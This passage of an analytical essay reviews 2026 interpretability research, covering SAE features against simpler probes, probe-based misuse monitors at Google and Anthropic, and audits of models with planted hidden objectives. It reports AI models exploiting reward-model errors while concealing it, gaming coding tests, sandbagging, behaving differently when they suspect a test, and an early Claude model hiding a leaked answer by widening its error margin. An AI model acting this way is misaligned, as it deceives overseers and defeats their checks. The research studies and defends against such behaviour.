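By early December 2026, nobody outside Goodfire seemed to have repeated the 90% audit. Two groups had tested related claims, and their results support somewhat different conclusions.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), applies the companion paper's measure of how many neurons matter to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The companion paper kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons (7.8%) in each layer's chosen experts and left untouched one expert that is always on. inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% rise in error and measured how many neurons each model needed for every token. In the Gemma 3 family, which has no experts and uses all its neurons, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. Larger models do need a smaller share, as Cammarata's view would suggest, but even the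 largest Gemma 3 model needs far more than 7.8%.

The number of neurons also rose about twentyfold from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest. This matters because someone explaining an answer has to account for individual neurons, not a percentage of them. But inneratom-ai didn't look at what any neuron means, so the increase isn't evidence against the claim that most neurons have one job.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) comes closer to testing the meanings, because it examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Shone and Dunlap did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which is separate from Goodfire but has invested in it.

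One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, becomes active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it pushes the model towards the word "John". The mixture can look arbitrary if we consider only when the neuron is active, and an existing automated description based on that information doesn't mention John. The neuron has this effect when its activation is negative, so someone who looked only at positive activations would have missed it.

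Shone and Dunlap support Cammarata's general view that researchers gave up on neurons partly because they were describing them badly. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which should make it easier to relate neurons in different parts of a model. Their 1% counts occasions on which a neuron adds two things at once, so it doesn't measure the same thing as his 2 to 4%. A neuron that adds "John" on one occasion and something unrelated on another wouldn't be counted. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent related concepts, so people can still read the fact, but they won't find it in any one place.

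### Forty-seven billion pairs

Even if every description were right, much would remain unexplained. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Potts thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

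Hilton's figure is about how much of a model's workings researchers can explain, while Cammarata's is about how many of its parts have a short description, so the two don't contradict each other. It isn't clear how anyone would calculate 0.01%, and it is probably best read as a vivid way of saying "almost nothing". But Hilton is right that the two can be very far apart, because researchers could have a short description of every part and still be unable to explain how the parts work together.

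At one second per pair, checking all 47 billion pairs of neurons in GPT-2 XL would take about 1,500 years. There are about 4.8 quadrillion groups of three. GPT-2 XL is also an old and rather small model, and leading models have millions of neurons.

These numbers overstate how hard it is to explain something a model has already done, because most neurons are nearly inactive at any moment. The 320 strongest neurons in one layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B form only 51,040 pairs, which a computer can check quickly. This supports Cammarata's hope that data about which neurons influence which will narrow the search. The problem still grows with the model. If the largest Gemma 3 model needs twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, there are about 400 times as many pairs to consider.

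The larger numbers are more relevant to a developer who wants to predict what a model might do. The active set changes with every token, and a dangerous combination may involve neurons that have never been strongly active together in any text researchers have examined. testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the field originally hoped to anticipate problems nobody had yet seen. Descriptions of individual neurons will help with this only if people can work out what the neurons do in new combinations. Cammarata accepts that whether they can is an open question. According to Newsroom America, he says that some readers have taken his claims too far and that his good news has limits and is not a full solution.

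Some of his admirers are also cautious. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Hyperdimensional's hopeful response to the essay, allows that he may be right about the breakthrough but wrong about what it means. testingthewaters praises Goodfire's work but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to models with secret designs. Some of it probably does, since open models as different as Qwen and Llama have given broadly encouraging results. But outsiders can't examine a closed model's neurons, so only its developer can find out.

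## Do learned features outperform simpler tools?

Even a good description of a feature has practical value only if it helps someone do a job better than they could with existing tools. Since early 2025, several teams have tested the features that SAEs learn against older, simpler methods, and the features have mostly performed worse. One of those simpler methods, the probe, is now used in commercial products, and people disagree about whether that counts as a success for interpretability.

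### Harmful intent on unfamiliar data

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Nanda's team ran the test that led Google DeepMind to give SAEs lower priority in March 2025. The team had put a great deal of effort into SAEs but had no list of true features to check the results against, so the researchers looked for a task that people outside interpretability would care about. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to serve ambitious goals, SAEs should already make something new possible.

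They chose the task of detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, including kinds of prompt that weren't in the detector's training data. They expected SAEs to have an advantage because a linear probe gives a weight to every number in an activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe that uses only a few readable features should be less likely to do this.

The model was Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The 4,046 training prompts included harmful requests and ordinary instructions, some of which the researchers had altered to make the job harder. A few alterations disguised a harmful request. Others quoted a dangerous-sounding text but asked only for something innocent, such as its word count. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different alterations.

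They scored each detector by its AUROC, the chance that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A single SAE feature couldn't separate even the training prompts properly. Combinations of about 20 features could, and they also handled new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

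One reason may be that the SAE discarded information that hardly mattered until the data changed. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of on the activation itself. This lowered the score by about 0.001 on the training prompts but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar ones.

Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether SAEs were at fault more generally. Perhaps Gemma has no single concept of harmful intent, so even a perfect SAE wouldn't have a feature for it, and the probe had found a useful mixture of many concepts. Or perhaps the concept exists and the SAE failed to learn it. Either way, a developer who wants to catch harmful requests is no better off. But the task was so easy for the linear probe that SAEs could at best have tied with it. The team said this result alone wouldn't have changed its plans. It was persuaded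 by similar failures elsewhere and by how rarely anyone had found a realistic task on which SAEs won.

### Trying 113 tasks

One of those other failures came from a much broader study. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline made the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They compared two toolkits, one with five standard methods for training probes and the other with the same five plus probes built on SAE features. For each task, they picked the method from each toolkit that did best on one set of examples and used it on a second set.

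Someone who tries dozens of SAEs and reports the one with the best final score will sometimes beat the standard methods by luck. This design guards against that common error because a lucky choice does badly on the second set. Under ordinary conditions, the person with SAEs chose them for 14 of the 113 tasks and got slightly worse results on average.

There was more reason to expect SAEs to help when good training data was scarce, so the researchers tested them with as few as two examples, with one answer much rarer than the other, and with up to half the examples labeled incorrectly. SAEs did not improve average performance in any of these conditions. They also did worse overall than a standard linear probe when the test data differed from the training data.

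In one of these cases, a sensible label was misleading. An SAE feature labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The label was accurate for the English phrase but didn't mention this limitation, which is what a user would most have needed to know.

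Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found that SAEs were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse when they used information from every token in a prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they tried the Anthropic approach, the share of tasks on which SAEs did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine information from all the tokens too, and the share fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a blog post about the project, reports that the researchers repeatedly found promising results for SAEs that disappeared once they put enough work into the simpler alternative.

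Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote both studies, so the results aren't fully independent. But both studies mainly used SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained and released, and the blog post says its writers badly wanted SAEs to win. Any bias from those hopes probably favoured the SAEs.

Improved SAE designs might do better. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer ones seemed slightly better at these tasks, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

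### Steering against a well-written instruction

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering as well as detection. Potts, who defends the field's record, is a coauthor. The researchers took 500 concepts at a time from the published labels of SAE features and had a language model write 144 short training examples for each, half about the concept and half not. The examples for one concept cost less than a cent.

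To test detection, they asked each method whether new passages contained the concept. Some passages were deliberately tricky and used a related word in a different sense. To test steering, they gave two small Gemma models an ordinary instruction and used each method to work the concept into the answer. Another language model rated the answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

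$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a single rating of zero makes the score zero. A model that writes fluently about the Golden Gate Bridge but doesn't answer the question would therefore score zero.

| Method | Detection (1 is perfect) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained changes to activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
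| LoRA (light retraining of weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both jobs) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Prompting worked best for steering, by a wide margin, and simple directions worked best for detection. The SAE detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when the researchers ignored the published labels and used the training examples to find the best feature for each concept, so many of the labels must have been poor. But a program that only counted words, with no access to the model's activations, did nearly as well, scoring 0.914.

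Finding a better detector didn't improve steering. The linear probe was among the best methods at detection but among the worst at steering, so success at one task is weak evidence of success at the other.

### Better labels in 2026

The poor labels were a reason to test SAE features again. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) labelled the features using people's topic tags instead of a language model. The tags came from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". Jørgensen and Hansen looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and quiet on others, kept only the 50 best matches, and chose a suitable steering strength for each. On several forums, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench.

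Their full title claims that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, which is more than this result supports. The LoRA score of roughly 0.6 comes from Wu and colleagues, who tested the same model on a different set of concepts. The new concepts were probably easier, because prompting also scored higher on them than before. Prompting still beat the SAEs. Each SAE had about 131,000 features, so the success of the best 50 is weak evidence about the rest.

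AxBench made SAE features look nearly useless for steering, but the retest suggests that much of the fault lay with the labels and the choice of features. Features also steered almost as well when the researchers chose them only by how well they matched the tags, without first checking whether they affected the model's output. This is good evidence that some features do what their labels suggest, but it doesn't give a developer who wants a model to mention baseball a reason to use an SAE instead of a prompt.

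Jørgensen and Hansen say the comparison with prompting may seem unfair, since developers train chatbots to follow instructions. That doesn't matter for most practical purposes, but in some cases an instruction can't work. If a developer wants to know how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, telling it to treat the test as real will probably make it more suspicious. Subtracting an evaluation-awareness direction, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, avoids this problem. Steering is most valuable where an instruction would spoil the result, and AxBench doesn't include such cases. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model and recommend it more for research than for products.

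### Finding what nobody thought to look for

The main defence of SAEs is that these comparisons test the wrong thing. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the methods that beat SAEs work only if somebody names the concept first, but an SAE's most valuable features may be those nobody expected.

The studies in which SAEs performed worse contain some evidence for this. Smith and colleagues found that one of the features that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a detector could have done well by checking the punctuation. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences before the main experiment. They doubt they would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data. The SAEs therefore contributed to the linear probe's score of 0.999, because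 without the correction the probe might have learned to detect question marks and done worse on the unfamiliar prompts.

Kantamneni and colleagues had two similar experiences. In a dataset meant to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's, a feature for full stops did surprisingly well because the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a feature repeatedly conflicted with the official labels, and those sentences often did look ungrammatical. When three language models voted on a sample of the sentences, the result differed from the official label in 25% of cases. That may overstate the problem, since native speakers had disagreed with only 13% of the labels when the dataset's creators checked it.

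They then showed that simpler methods could find the same things. A linear probe trained on the human-or-ChatGPT data, for instance, responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on other text. They concluded that SAEs had no clear advantage here either.

I don't think this settles the question, because in each case the researchers first noticed the problem by using an SAE. Knowing about the full stops then made it much easier to recognise the clue in the linear probe's results. A fair test of discovery would give one team SAEs and another only simple tools, hand both the same flawed datasets, and count the flaws each finds in a week. Until someone does this, the evidence suggests that SAEs help people notice things, but not that they are necessary.

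The grammar dataset also provides one comparison that the SAE won. All the methods were about equally accurate overall, but the single SAE feature did considerably better than the linear probe on the sentences with wrong labels. This is probably because the probe had learned some of the errors in its training labels, whereas the SAE had learned its feature without labels.

These discoveries were useful, but they were about data. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers could use Gemma's SAEs in this way to clean a dataset for a different model. The greater hope is that SAEs will reveal a fault in the model itself that nobody suspected, and model audits test that more directly.

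### Why probes take so little computing

While SAEs were doing worse than simpler tools in these comparisons, developers began to use probes to monitor their products, mostly because probes need little computation. Suppose that each activation contains 8,192 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, which takes about 16,000 operations per token. The usual alternative is a separate language model that reads the conversation. A model with 8 billion parameters does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 16 billion operations per token, roughly a million times as many as the probe.

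The probe needs little computation because it only reads activations that the chatbot must compute anyway to answer a request, and these already reflect what the request is about. In practice, the probe reduces computation by less than a millionfold, for reasons that differ between products.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind probes that Google DeepMind has put into the public versions of Gemini. The probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which is difficult because such requests resemble those of people who defend computer systems and, to a lesser extent, ordinary programming questions. Checking every conversation with an equally capable language model could double the cost of the service.

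The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro used as monitors, and more accurate than the smaller Flash Lite. They cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. They are more elaborate than a single dot product, which partly explains the difference from the theoretical figure. A simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, which worked poorly on long documents because a few relevant words have little effect on the average. One of the new designs scores every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest score.

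The researchers also combined the two kinds of monitor. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer serious errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The probe costs almost nothing, so Flash processed only about 2% of the prompts. Passing on 8% seemed to bring the error rate below that of either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide. However, Kramár and colleagues found that their methods didn't significantly reduce the success of people who adapt their attacks to the monitor.

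### Weapons questions and personal data

Anthropic has used separate language models, called constitutional classifiers, to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude and raised the share of conversations Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. A later version was harder to get past because it checked each answer together with the question, but it cost about 50% more than the earlier one.

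Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used probes to reduce the computing needed to screen exchanges. A linear probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, where another probe and a separate classifier evaluate them together. The system uses about 40 times less computing than the version that checked questions and answers together. If the earlier percentages still apply, it adds a little under 1% to the computing needed to run Claude. The probes account for only part of this reduction. A two-stage system without them already used 5.4 times less computing, partly because of newer classifiers and better engineering, and the probes reduced it by a further factor of about eight.

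Cunningham and colleagues tried the system on real traffic in a shadow deployment, where it judged conversations without blocking any. It flagged 0.05% of them. That is encouraging, but a monitor that misses a lot can also have a low flag rate. The evidence on misses comes from people Anthropic invited to attack the system. In more than 1,700 hours, none found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

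The probe and the separate classifier also tended to detect different things, so together they did better than either alone. Nanda's case for using several imperfect safeguards depends on the safeguards having different weaknesses, and this result is modest evidence that a probe and a separate classifier do.

The probes in both of these systems read the activations directly. Goodfire instead used SAE features in a monitor it built for Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, to remove personal data such as names and addresses before other software processes a message. *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* describes this as the first known use of SAEs for this kind of safeguard in a business. Goodfire had to train its detectors on invented messages and then use them on real ones. It reports that probes built on SAE features performed better under these conditions than the alternatives, and that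 they also had an advantage in languages other than English and when some training labels were wrong.

Kantamneni and colleagues found no such advantage with wrong labels or changed data. One reason for caution about Goodfire's result is that the company sells interpretability tools and chose which result to publish. But the tasks also differ, which could explain the disagreement. Smith and colleagues noticed that SAEs tend to do best with simple concepts that have a feature of their own. A telephone number is much simpler than harmful intent, so it would be unsurprising if SAEs detected telephone numbers well but harmful intent poorly.

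Goodfire says Rakuten's probes are 10 to 500 times cheaper than a language model that does the same job with similar accuracy, though elsewhere it gives the range as 15 to 500 times. The saving is probably smaller than Google's because Rakuten's probes read the activations of a second model, which adds the cost of running that model alongside the main one. In February 2026, a notice on Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* announced the end of the company's public SAE demo and API. This could simply reflect a change in what Goodfire sells, but it doesn't suggest that demand for SAEs is surging.

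### Who deserves the credit

These monitors are among the clearest practical benefits of interpretability. But the benefit may not come from understanding the model, since researchers can train a probe to detect cyberattacks without knowing how Gemini represents them.

Some of the work on probes for Gemini is good engineering that would work equally well even if everything researchers believed about features were wrong. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves programs by trial and error, to search for better probe designs, and it found one that beat the standard designs. They also trained the same probe many times from different random starting points and kept the versions that worked best.

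The field can still claim some credit. Orgad and colleagues require that an insight lead to an action that people wouldn't have taken otherwise. The insight here is that a model's activations contain information about what a user wants, and that a very simple program can read it. A 2016 paper proposed linear probes as a way to understand the layers of a network, and interpretability researchers have spent years finding out what probes can detect. Rakuten's results suggest that the insight is useful. On the measure Goodfire reports, the probe scored 96%, while asking the same model to find the personal data scored 51%, so the model's activations evidently contained information that asking didn't bring out.

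But others might have built these monitors without interpretability research. Engineers have long trained small classifiers on the internal numbers of larger networks, and the makers of Stable Diffusion's filter did something similar without a detailed account of features. It is hard to say how much sooner the monitors arrived because of the research.

Some of the field's influence has come through people and ideas. Hoagy Cunningham, who led Anthropic's work with Jerry Wei, was the lead author of the 2023 SAE paper that expressed hope for a complete list of a model's features. Several of the people behind Gemini's probes had previously built SAEs. On AxBench, LoReFT came second to prompting at steering and did better than LoRA. Wu and colleagues treat LoReFT as a rival to interpretability methods, but Orgad and colleagues report that interpretability findings inspired it. A funder judging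 whether the field has produced anything useful should count this influence.

Much less of this evidence should count when judging whether explaining features pays off, because the methods that came with explanations mostly lost and most of the winning methods had none. Even at Rakuten, the SAE's features may have helped only because they gave the probe better inputs, which doesn't require anyone to read their labels.

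A more direct test would be whether people who read the explanations can build a better detector. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a small version of this with three detectors that did badly on unfamiliar data, each made from eight SAE features. One language model described every feature, a second ranked the features by how relevant they sounded to the task, and the researchers dropped those that seemed unrelated. This raised the score by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the third task seemed to need all eight features. These gains recovered only a small part of what the detectors had lost when the data changed.

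## Does looking inside a model find faults that testing misses?

SAE features mostly did worse than simpler tools when researchers knew what they wanted to detect. In an alignment audit, the auditors don't know this beforehand, so tools for looking inside a model should be more useful. The evidence comes from controlled tests, in which researchers plant a fault and see who can find it, and from real audits, in which a developer examines a model it may release and has no known answer to check its findings against.

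### The paper that didn't exist

The best-known planted fault comes from the exercise Amodei cited, which Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused this model, describe two stages. In the first, Marks and colleagues trained the model on invented documents about a nonexistent University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 supposed preferences of reward models, such as for chocolate in recipes and for answers that don't send people to a doctor. In the second, they trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences while hiding that it was doing so.

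Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only converse with it. A team could have come across the invented documents by searching the training data, so access to the weights may not explain the three teams' success.

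Anthropic researchers later replaced the teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit under different conditions. An agent with an SAE succeeded if the SAE's own training data included the invented documents, and failed otherwise. The SAE may therefore have served mainly as an indirect way to search the documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their agents an activation verbaliser they had trained only on general text. An agent succeeded if it showed that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited known errors in reward models. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the verbaliser on the answer, and found descriptions that mentioned "known reward model biases". Agents could succeed without access to the training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. An SAE trained on general text had features for separate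 quirks, including the chocolate, but none for the idea connecting them, and it didn't reliably help the agents.

This is probably the best controlled evidence that an internal tool can find something other methods miss, but the result depended on the choice of layer, and an auditor might not know which one to use. The researchers used a layer where earlier work had already located reward-model bias. At a later layer, the verbaliser often mentioned individual quirks but not reward models. Agents that could search only the documents from the first stage also did well without the verbaliser, which was almost a distraction to them. The method's inventors also revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. This was reasonable because the old rules undervalued some good reports, but an outside judge would have been better.

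### Fifty-six models with a secret

Success on one model might reflect something peculiar to that model. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, giving each version one of 14 hidden behaviours and building each behaviour in four ways. Some versions flatter users, some subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests, and some write code that passes its tests without solving the problem. In each version, the researchers planted the behaviour with either example conversations or documents that described it, then trained the model not to confess, using either a milder method or a stricter one that penalised confessions directly.

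An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and text completion, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Conversation and simulated user messages, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
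| Conversation and forced openings, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Conversation and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box methods. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. In the second, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. In the third, the agent writes the first few words of the model's answer. These tools made almost no difference when the agent had to think of the prompts itself, but they worked once a second model supplied a varied batch of prompts.

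Internal tools helped only with the easiest group of models, those that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. The five tools averaged a 46.9% success rate on this group, compared with 40.2% for conversation alone. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations and received the milder training. On models that had received the stricter training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

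An average can hide cases in which an internal tool was valuable. One model criticised AI regulation, but only when someone brought up specific legislation. With conversation alone, the agent discovered this in 1 run out of 16. With an SAE it succeeded in 8, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. With a verbaliser it succeeded in 14. The internal tools therefore helped find a behaviour that ordinary questioning usually missed, but better questioning also found it, with two of the black-box tools succeeding in 15 runs. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. No internal tool helped find this, while simulated user messages exposed it in 14 or 15 runs out of 16, because the model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic.

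The agent was responsible for some of these failures. For the model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE correctly pointed to features about the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Steering towards honesty caused a different problem, since it made models admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may use such evidence better. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so these results may understate how useful internal tools would be to a good investigator, though black-box tools would presumably be more useful to a good investigator too.

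Conversation seems too weak to detect at least one kind of fault, which is a model deliberately doing badly in tests of its abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify the models that did this. This makes sense, because a model that hides an ability can give the same answers as a model that lacks it. But the result doesn't show that internal tools would have identified them.

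### What a planted fault leaves behind

A planted fault may be unusually easy to see from the inside, because researchers plant it by training a finished model a little further on a narrow set of examples. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that such training changes a small, readable part of the model's representations. A fault that develops during ordinary training could be spread much more widely, and nobody would have an untouched copy of the model to compare it with.

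The auditors also have help they wouldn't get in real life. They know the model has a fault, and in AuditBench they get ten guesses at it. A developer examining a new model doesn't know whether it has a fault, can't list every fault it might have, and can't tell when to stop looking.

Other differences make planted faults harder to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist confession, while many real faults are obvious. Anyone could see, for instance, that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was answering English questions in Russian, but it was hard to find out why.

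It is hard to say which effect is larger. The average success rate on the same 14 behaviours was 51.3% in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest, and the groups differed only in how the researchers had planted and hidden the behaviours. Nobody knows which group a dangerous future model would resemble. Developers can therefore use tests on planted faults to rule out tools that fail even on easy cases, but not to estimate how likely a tool is to catch a real fault.

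### Removing the suspicion of a test

Most of the published detail on real audits comes from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it issues on each model's abilities and safety. In them, Anthropic most regularly uses interpretability to check whether a model behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested. The September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, both in "honeypots", which tempt a model to misbehave, and in longer conversations with an automated auditor.

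When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's recognition that it was being tested, the model became modestly more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. Other tests showed little change. Anthropic offered two explanations. The model may be more helpful to criminals in real use than the tests had suggested. Or asking "is this a test?" may be one way it recognises suspicious requests, in which case it would also ask this in real use, and the suppression only removed a useful habit. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, wonders why nobody tested which explanation is right, since it doesn't seem very difficult.

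Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a verbaliser on real conversations with Claude, including ones that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as attempted jailbreaks, and found few signs of evaluation awareness. If the model used the suspicion of a test to recognise real misuse, we would expect to see that suspicion more often in these conversations. This makes the first, more worrying explanation somewhat more likely.

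Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview contains the most careful version of the experiment. The researchers contrasted pairs of prompts to make three directions, for recognising a test, knowing that somebody was monitoring the output, and behaving differently when observed. Any interference with a model's activations might change its behaviour, so they also made control directions from sentences unrelated to safety, such as ones about a train arriving at or leaving a station. Suppressing the three real directions moderately increased bad behaviour, and the largest effect was again on cooperation with misuse. But no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, and even with the directions suppressed, the model behaved better overall than unmodified Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

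Behavioural tests alone couldn't have provided that reassurance, because the model might have recognised all of them as tests. The experiment isn't conclusive, since the researchers could suppress the directions only slightly before the output degenerated, and some awareness may have survived. They also used an early version of the model. Still, the experiment gives a rough idea of how much the good result depended on the model recognising the tests.

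According to allthings.how, a technology site, the same kind of suppression increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, and Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't fully resolved the matter before releasing the model. Looking inside the model had produced a warning that ordinary testing missed. Fewer than 1% of the conversations in Anthropic's main audit mentioned a test, so someone who only read them would have had little reason to worry.

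Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners because its tests had shown that the model could find and exploit serious security holes in operating systems and browsers. Interpretability didn't decide how this model was released either.

### Suspicions that stay unspoken

Researchers can suppress evaluation awareness to see how a model behaves without it, and they can use verbalisers to estimate how common it is. In the automated audits of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, mostly with no mention of it in the text, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. As a check, it examined about 2,700 turns from real programming sessions inside the company. Only seven showed such signs, and none mentioned a test.

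Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6. They examined descriptions of 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware of being tested if any description referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts met this standard in ten of the evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. A transcript can easily meet the standard by accident, since a grader that wrongly flagged one description in a thousand would count about 5% of transcripts as aware. The researchers estimated the background rate at about 4%, so figures just above 5% are weak evidence of awareness.

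The researchers have better evidence that the method measures something real. When they rewrote the questions in eleven evaluations to sound like ordinary requests, the rate of evaluation awareness fell or stayed the same in every one, though several of the differences were within the margin of error. Steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness also moved the rate in the expected direction.

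However, they didn't compare the verbaliser with simply asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. They accept that asking might also work, but object that the question could prompt the model to work out something it hadn't considered at the time, and that a deceptive model might lie. Both objections are sensible, but here too nobody knows whether the internal tool works better than a far simpler baseline. On Mythos Preview, a second internal tool, a probe for evaluation awareness, was noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbaliser's results.

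### Evidence about motives

Anthropic also used SAE features to monitor Mythos Preview during training. Researchers chose features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating for reward, and periodically sampled the model's training transcripts. A Claude-based system grouped the transcripts in which these features were unusually active and removed the harmless ones, such as fiction about deceitful characters. People then read the most worrying groups.

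In one transcript, the model had to delete some files but, because of a bug, had no tool for deletion, so it emptied them instead. As it did, a feature for guilt and shame became active. The workaround was valid, and somebody reading the transcript might have passed over it. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding a model for something it represents as wrong could teach it to ignore other restrictions. According to the card, the company sometimes corrected training problems that this monitoring revealed. This is probably the clearest change of practice in these audits. The company did not train the model directly on the feature activations, which would have risked the problem Amodei warned about, that a model could learn to appear sound to interpretability tools while still having faults.

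We don't know how many of these transcripts a language model would have picked out just by reading them. In most of the published examples, the behaviour is visible in the text, as when the model searches for files with grading criteria or opens a program it wasn't supposed to use. The internal evidence mostly adds information about why the model acted as it did.

The best example comes from an early version of Mythos Preview, which had been instructed not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing something else, it ran a search that was too broad and returned the answer. The model submitted this number without disclosing the leak, and widened the margin of error around it to avoid suspicion. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, but features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active once the answer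 appeared. Anthropic concluded that the model found the answer by accident but covered up the leak deliberately.

The model had already revealed the cover-up in its written reasoning, where it wrote that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". So the internal evidence mainly supports the claim that the search was innocent, and only weakly, because it rests on the absence of certain features. In another case in the same card, the verbaliser repeatedly described the model as thinking about a grader while it deleted a test file, but the SAE had no matching feature active. Anthropic attributed this to the limits of the SAE, which may have been too small to learn the feature. If so, missing features are weak evidence in the leaked-answer case too.

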